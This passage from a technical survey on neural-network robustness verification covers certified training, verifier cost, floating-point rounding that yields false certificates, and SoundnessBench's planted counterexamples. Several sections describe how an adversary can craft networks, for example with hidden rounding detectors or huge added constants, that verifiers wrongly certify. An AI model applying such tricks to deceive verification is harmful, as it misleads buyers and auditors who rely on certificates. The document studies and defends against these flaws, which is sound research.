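Mao and colleagues had found signs of this on MNIST at ε = 0.3. In the earlier literature, the best method left 6.38% of the images uncertified and IBP left 6.90%. After equal tuning, the figures were 6.05% and 6.20%, so the lead shrank from 52 images in 10,000 to 15. They also counted how many of six certifiably trained networks had a robustness proof at this radius for each test image. All six had a proof for 9,180 images, and none had one for 452. If the networks had failed independently, we would expect about 6,816 images with six proofs and practically none with no proof. The choice of training method affected only the remaining 368 images.

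SortNet, a different network design from 2022, has done better at 8/255. Its layers limit how far any change to the input can move the output, so its robustness does not depend on the training loss alone. Müller and colleagues list it with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, about five points above the best certified result at this radius in the table above. But at 2/255, its certified accuracy was almost six points below SABR's.

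### The cost of the proofs

Certified training makes verification possible, but often not cheap. The six networks behind the hard benchmark in the 2026 competition were all products of MTL-IBP, and α,β-CROWN timed out on almost 5% of their test images. The figures from Ladner and colleagues give these ranges for the true robust accuracy, with the time-outs counted as robust at the upper end:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
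|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

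In all three pairs the ranges overlap, so the verifier could not establish whether widening the network made it more or less robust.

Time-outs were much rarer at 8/255 than at 2/255, although a larger perturbation set usually makes proofs harder. This may be because networks trained for the larger radius had to adapt more strongly to the boxes. Mao and colleagues measured this adaptation with a ratio that is close to 1 when box bounds nearly match the exact range of the outputs and close to 0 when they are far too wide. Networks trained for large radii had much higher ratios than those trained for small ones. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios near 0. Their training had relied less on the boxes, so a verifier has to split more cases.

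Kaulen and colleagues question whether the long runs are worthwhile. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. They would like researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of extending time limits to prove a few more images. A short limit is enough to compare training methods, but it doesn't help an operator who needs a proof for a particular image that timed out.

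### A claim that PGD training certifies better

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report nearly the opposite of these results. They trained small networks, with about 191,000 parameters and mostly fully connected layers, and checked them with attacks and the bounds behind α,β-CROWN. On MNIST, IBP did better than PGD training at most radii. On CIFAR-10 these shares of the images received proofs:

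| Training | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| IBP, trained at 2/255 | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| PGD, trained at 8/255 | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

They conclude that PGD training is the better choice for provable robustness on complex datasets, and emphasise its 94% against IBP's 1%.

Those two percentages are for different radii. The 94% is for ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so an attacker who had to save the altered image in one could not change any pixel by so little. At that radius, IBP reached 78% and ordinary training 82%. PGD is also far ahead at ε = 0.008, just above the usual 2/255, so the small radius doesn't explain the whole result.

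Sampling error can't explain it either. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 512 random images at each radius, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points at 94% and four at 58%.

A more serious problem is that Deshmukh and colleagues' percentages probably cover only images that the network already classified correctly. The paper gives no clean accuracies, but certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a certified accuracy of 94% would require a clean accuracy of at least 94%. Mao and colleagues' convolutional network reached only 91.27% with ordinary training and 78.71% with PGD training at 8/255, and a small, mostly fully connected network is very unlikely to do better. If Deshmukh and colleagues' PGD network had a clean accuracy of 78.71%, the 58% at 0.008 would be a certified accuracy of about 46%, compared with 55.99% for the IBP network in the earlier table at almost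 the same radius.

The PGD network also trained at four times the radius of the IBP network, which gives it an advantage at every radius in the table. The IBP training itself seems to have failed. It used a radius of 2/255, or 0.0078, so if the network's IBP loss had been low on most test images, box bounds alone would have proved those images robust at 0.006. Only 1% were proved robust at that radius, and the IBP network never did better than the one with ordinary training.

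The number of inputs alone cannot explain why the IBP result fell to zero on CIFAR-10 in Deshmukh and colleagues' study. They suggest that IBP fails because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values and MNIST images only 784, although they acknowledge that CIFAR-10 images are also more complex. However, the IBP network in Mao and colleagues' study also had 3,072 inputs. On TinyImageNet, which has 12,288, IBP still achieved a certified accuracy of 19.82% at 1/255 and a clean accuracy of 26.77%.

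The MNIST figures cannot all be right. The share of images with proofs rises from 18% at radius ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08 for the IBP network, and from 30% to 65% for the PGD network. Every proof at 0.08 also covers 0.01, so the share at 0.01 should be at least as high. Drawing new images for each radius could change the share by a few points, but not by 35 or 60. There must be an error in the training, the checking or the reporting, and until someone finds it, the CIFAR-10 figures are weak evidence too.

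Verifiers can plausibly still prove a lot about a small adversarially trained network, especially at radii well below the training radius. MIPVerify certified more than 90% of the MNIST images for two such networks at ε = 0.1. The near-zero results for PGD come from seven-layer networks and do not apply to every adversarially trained network.

### When the analyser matches the training

Certified accuracy measures how well a network suits the analyser as well as how robust it is. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested two digit classifiers of the same size at ε = 0.1. One had trained with a linear-program bound. The other had trained with a bound on its gradients that comes from semidefinite programming, a slower and often tighter kind of relaxation. They checked both with a linear-program analyser and with a semidefinite analyser that neither network had trained on:

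| | Semidefinite training | Linear-program training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by the linear-program analyser | 42% | 82% |
| Proved by the semidefinite analyser | 88% | 88% |
| Not broken by PGD | 90% | 88% |

The other rows show that the true robust accuracy on the tested images is 88% for the network with linear-program training and between 88% and 90% for the other. The second network is therefore at least as robust as the first, although the linear-program analyser alone makes the first look almost twice as robust. The sample was probably small, because the semidefinite analyser needed an average of five and a half hours per image, but a gap of 40 points on the same images does not depend on the sample size.

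The choice of analyser can also change which training method seems best. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks using SABR with λ from 0.0125 to 1, and verified each on 1,000 images with boxes, DeepPoly and MN-BaB. At λ = 1, where SABR is the same as IBP, the three analysers gave similar results. As λ decreased, the share of images that boxes could prove robust dropped quickly, while the share that MN-BaB could prove robust increased at first. A researcher with only boxes would have chosen IBP over SABR, even though SABR's networks were more accurate and a better verifier could prove them robust on more images.

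A milder form of this bias may remain in Kaulen and colleagues' fronts. They used α,β-CROWN only on the settings that did best under faster analysers, so they might have dropped a setting whose robustness only branch and bound can prove.

Comparing certified accuracies puts adversarial training at the greatest disadvantage, because it has no matching analyser. A fairer test compares one network's certified accuracy with the other's accuracy under attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verifier proved the MTL-IBP network robust on 93.90% of the images, while AutoAttack showed that the PGD network is robust on at most 93.83%. The MTL-IBP network is therefore more robust on this test set, no matter how poorly the verifier works on PGD-trained networks. The proven lead of seven images in 10,000 is far too small to show that the method is better in general. The same test can't rank MTL-IBP against EDAC,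 which kept 95.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, because nobody knows how many of those images are really robust.

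## When a certificate is wrong

All the certified accuracies so far depend on the proofs behind them being correct. An analyser's designers can prove that their method is sound, but the theorem covers only a network that computes with exact real numbers and a program that carries out the method without mistakes. A certificate can be false because the deployed network rounds almost every number it computes, or because the analyser, which is a large program, contains a bug.

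### Rounding and the order of addition

Many networks compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) fits into this format, but just above that only the even ones do. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two numbers that the computer can store, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 2²⁴. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the steps:

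$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad 1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24}) = 1$$

With 64-bit numbers both sums give 1, and the same problem appears only at 2⁵³.

Each neuron in a network adds up many products. The order of these additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once, and parallel hardware may change it from one run to the next. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different scores on two machines.

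A verifier's own arithmetic also involves rounding. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the resulting interval always contains the exact value. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that the interval also contains the deployed network's rounded value if the network adds the same numbers in the same order and at the same precision as the verifier.

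The guarantee can fail if the deployed network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Suppose the verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2²⁴ + 2. A deployed network that starts with 2²⁴ rounds away each 1 and gets 2²⁴, which is below the verifier's lower bound.

Adding the largest number first gives the lowest result in this example, but not always. For 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, starting with the largest rounds each 1.25 up to 2 and gives 2²⁴ + 6, while starting with the smallest gives 2²⁴ + 4. The researchers suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard in general.

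### Networks built to exploit rounding

To show how much a deployed network can differ from the one a verifier analyses, the researchers altered a digit classifier that had undergone certified training at ε = 0.1. They added a neuron that computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. In one version, a result of 0 activates connections that shift all the class scores by one position. This network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

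Three other networks detect the order of addition instead. The researchers ran them in eight settings, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. One network's accuracy was 0.11% in five settings and 98.11% in the other three. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, it failed on single images but worked on batches of ten. Another network failed in only one setting, and the last in none.

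The researchers then ran eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepZ, DeepPoly, MN-BaB and two algorithms from α,β-CROWN, in ten configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. Nine configurations used 64-bit numbers, and all nine certified the network that gets almost every answer wrong when run with 32-bit numbers. These configurations reported certified accuracies of 94% to 97%, as they had for the unaltered classifier.

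Those certificates are true of the exact network, because (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic. The tenth configuration's error was worse. It ran an algorithm from α,β-CROWN with 32-bit numbers and certified 97% of the images for a network that fails whenever the detector's result is 1. That network fails in exact arithmetic too, so these certificates were false even under the ordinary definition of soundness. The tested version of α,β-CROWN ignored rounding errors in its bounds.

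All ten configurations rejected the order-detecting network that failed in five of the eight settings. That network also fails in exact arithmetic. Six configurations certified the network that failed in one setting. All ten certified the remaining network, which fails only if a computer adds one huge weight first or second when summing 513 numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* counts these last certificates as unsound because a computer could add the numbers in such an order, although none of the eight settings did.

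An older network, which Zombori and colleagues designed in 2021, targets rounding errors inside the verifier. It fooled three of the eight configurations that the researchers managed to run on it. All three used numerical optimisation as well as bounds.

### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Nobody would train a network like these by accident. Their detectors are easy to spot because they ignore the input image and contain weights with values in the millions. The researchers describe their motive as theoretical, but they suggest ways to hide a detector better, such as spreading the large weights over several layers or activating the detector only when a certain pixel is bright.

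Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on ordinary networks. The certifier in this test uses a number L that limits how fast the margin can change with Euclidean distance. It declares an image x robust if

$$m(x, y) > L\,\varepsilon$$

The certifier computes in exact arithmetic, and its developers have formally verified its code. Any false certificate should therefore come from rounding in the network.

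Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, which classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. They occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, whereas the standard radii for these networks run from 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard radii, a PGD search among images with whole grey levels found no false certificates. This is to be expected because rounding errors can break a certificate only if they exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which Lε overstates the real fall in the margin.

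With 16-bit numbers, the search found false certificates at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. These radii are still well below the standard ones, but the margin is smaller at lower precision.

A complete verifier lacks this safety buffer because it may certify an image whose smallest margin is barely above zero, but such images should be rare. If the smallest margins of a network's test images were spread evenly between −5 and 5, about one image in ten million would have a margin between 0 and 0.000001. For an ordinary 32-bit network, rounding probably changes certified accuracy far less than time-outs or sampling error do.

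The situation changes if an adversary chooses the weights. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a single addition can be off by about 0.03, and subtracting the constant later does not remove the error. Murray altered the other two networks in the same way:

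| Network | ε (Euclidean) | Added constant | Certificates refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 (7.9%) |

These counts are lower limits. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40% before the change, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. A buyer who checked only these two figures would notice nothing unusual. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern for people who receive a network from someone they do not trust.

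### Certificates that allow for rounding

Verifiers differ widely in how they treat rounding:

| Verifier | Treatment of rounding in its own bounds |
|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Rounds its box bounds outward, then passes the problem to a solver |
| DeepZ, DeepPoly | Use intervals as coefficients and add error terms |
| MN-BaB | Adds a small constant in some places |
| α,β-CROWN | Ignores it |

Outward rounding widens bounds, and the extra width can grow from layer to layer. Murray measured the effect with GPUPoly, a graphics-processor analyser from the same software package as DeepZ and DeepPoly. With 32-bit numbers, the unmodified program certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers. After a change reduced the allowance for rounding below its full size, the program still lost most of its certificates on three of the classifiers.

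Even careful outward rounding covers only the order of addition that the verifier uses. An operator could fix the order, precision and rounding rule in deployment, and set the verifier to use exactly the same ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* concludes that the bounds would then be sound for the deployed network. The certificate would apply only to that setting, and the operator would have to check that the order of addition stayed the same with any change to the library, the processor or even the batch size. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to limit, but the operator would have to convert the network to that format.

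Murray instead analyses the rounding separately. The new check requires

$$m(x, y) > L\,\varepsilon + D$$

where D is an upper bound on the total effect of rounding on the margin, both at x and at any other image within ε. This check rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. The cost is that some robust images no longer pass. Murray reports that the loss was small on every network except the CIFAR-10 classifier, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of it.

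The method currently covers only fully connected networks and Euclidean distance, so it does not apply to most of the certified accuracies in the earlier sections. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but nobody has formally verified the certifier, which is a separate Python program, so a programming error could still make its certificates false.

### Planting counterexamples to find bugs

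Bugs in verifiers are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer for a difficult image. If a tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the tool may have solved a harder problem than the others could, or it may have a bug. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. This is a reason to be cautious about ACT's unconfirmed proofs on the same benchmark in 2026.

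In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with counterexamples chosen in advance. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these inputs must be wrong.

They used small artificial inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values and random labels from two classes. For each network they drew 20 inputs and planted a counterexample near each of ten. Each planted counterexample changed every value by between 98% and 100% of ε, which put it close to a corner of the perturbation set. The other ten inputs had none planted, so developers could not assume that every proof would be false.

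The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{planted}} + L_{\text{adv}}$$

The planted part teaches the network to give each chosen counterexample the wrong label by a margin of only about 0.01, because a larger margin would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find. The other part, adversarial training with PGD, teaches the network to classify everything else in the perturbation sets correctly.

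The two parts conflict because a correction at one point tends to undo the training at others. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the PGD examples from the last 300 passes through the data, not just the latest ones. On four network settings that they tested without the older examples, none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden.

After training, they attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. They kept the 206 of 260 planted counterexamples that survived both. On the two networks where they measured it, the hidden counterexamples were on average 0.0003 and 0.0007 away from a correctly classified input, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2. Adversarial training can therefore produce a network that withstands strong attacks but still has adversarial examples, at least when the trainer plants them.

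### The bugs that SoundnessBench revealed

The benchmark contains the 206 inputs with hidden counterexamples and the 260 without planted ones. They belong to 26 networks, which include fully connected and convolutional designs and vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per input. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Kind of network |
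|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting ReLUs | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting ReLUs | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Vision transformers (19), tanh activation (10) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The last two did not support the vision transformers, so their clean records cover only the other networks.

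An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and outputs the average of the values at each position. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both computed bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which was written as if the window always moved by its own width. In networks where this was not true, the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers used the test cases to help fix the bug, and both verifiers include the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its connection to the quadratic-programming part of the Gurobi solver but have not found the specific cause.

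No verifier gave a false proof for the 137 hidden counterexamples in fully connected networks and convolutional networks with ReLUs and no pooling. This is reassuring, because most certified accuracies in the earlier sections come from such networks. But the test is not very sensitive. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the convolutional networks. The benchmark exposed a false proof only when they shrank the bounds by at least 26% or made the verifiers randomly skip at least 38% of subproblems.

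A verifier with a smaller bug may leave these inputs undecided instead of reporting a false proof. The same bug could still produce a false proof on another network with tighter bounds.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier that reports a proof usually outputs only a single word. Some verifiers also write out their reasoning so that a separate program can check each step.

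For a branch-and-bound proof, this record could list every split and a linear lower bound for every piece. For the earlier network with the margin ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2, where x lies between −1 and 1, the record would contain the split at x = 0, the bound 0.2 for the negative half and the bound x/2 + 0.2 for the positive half. The checker only has to confirm that these bounds are valid and positive and that the two halves cover the whole range. Because it doesn't search for good slopes or splits, its code can be much shorter than the verifier's and easier to trust.

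Proofs add work, because a search that examined a million pieces leaves a million bounds to store and check. According to Zhou and colleagues, proof production is also tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot be used to test most other tools. Even a checked proof about the exact network does not cover rounding in deployment. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

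### How the 2026 competition handles wrong answers

For now, the competition relies on comparing tools. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses must be right more than 93.75% of the time to gain points on average.

The organisers tightened the definition of a valid counterexample in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits slightly, to allow for rounding. Under that rule, one tool could correctly prove that a network was robust within ε while another received credit for an input just outside that limit. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the resulting scores.

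If the scores miss the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate class. Suppose a tool computes a margin of −0.00002 for its counterexample, but the organisers' software gives +0.00003. The tool still receives full points, because rounding may explain the difference, but the organisers do not use this counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

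In the main track, the competition recorded 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Penalties | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode logic formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
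| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logic formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The total number of penalties overstates how often verifiers gave false proofs. The late bug in Agate's counterexamples probably explains most of its 955 penalties. The other tools together received 180 penalties and gave more than 24,000 correct answers. Some of these 180 may also be for invalid counterexamples, which the table counts together with false proofs.

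The penalties can still be decisive. NeuralSAT correctly settled 963 of the 1,080 instances for the sentence classifiers, but its 86 errors there incurred 12,900 penalty points and reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

The low number of penalties is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because the comparison exposes a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 proofs. Agreement between tools can also be misleading when they share code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did with the pooling bug.

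Benchmarks with known answers are a stricter test. The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. Verifiers have become much better at finding counterexamples of this kind, with α,β-CROWN finding 45 and Vibecheck 39. Another benchmark used networks built from 100 logic formulas, half with a counterexample and half without. The organisers plan to explore using these answers to judge the tools directly, which would expose a false proof even when no competitor finds the counterexample.
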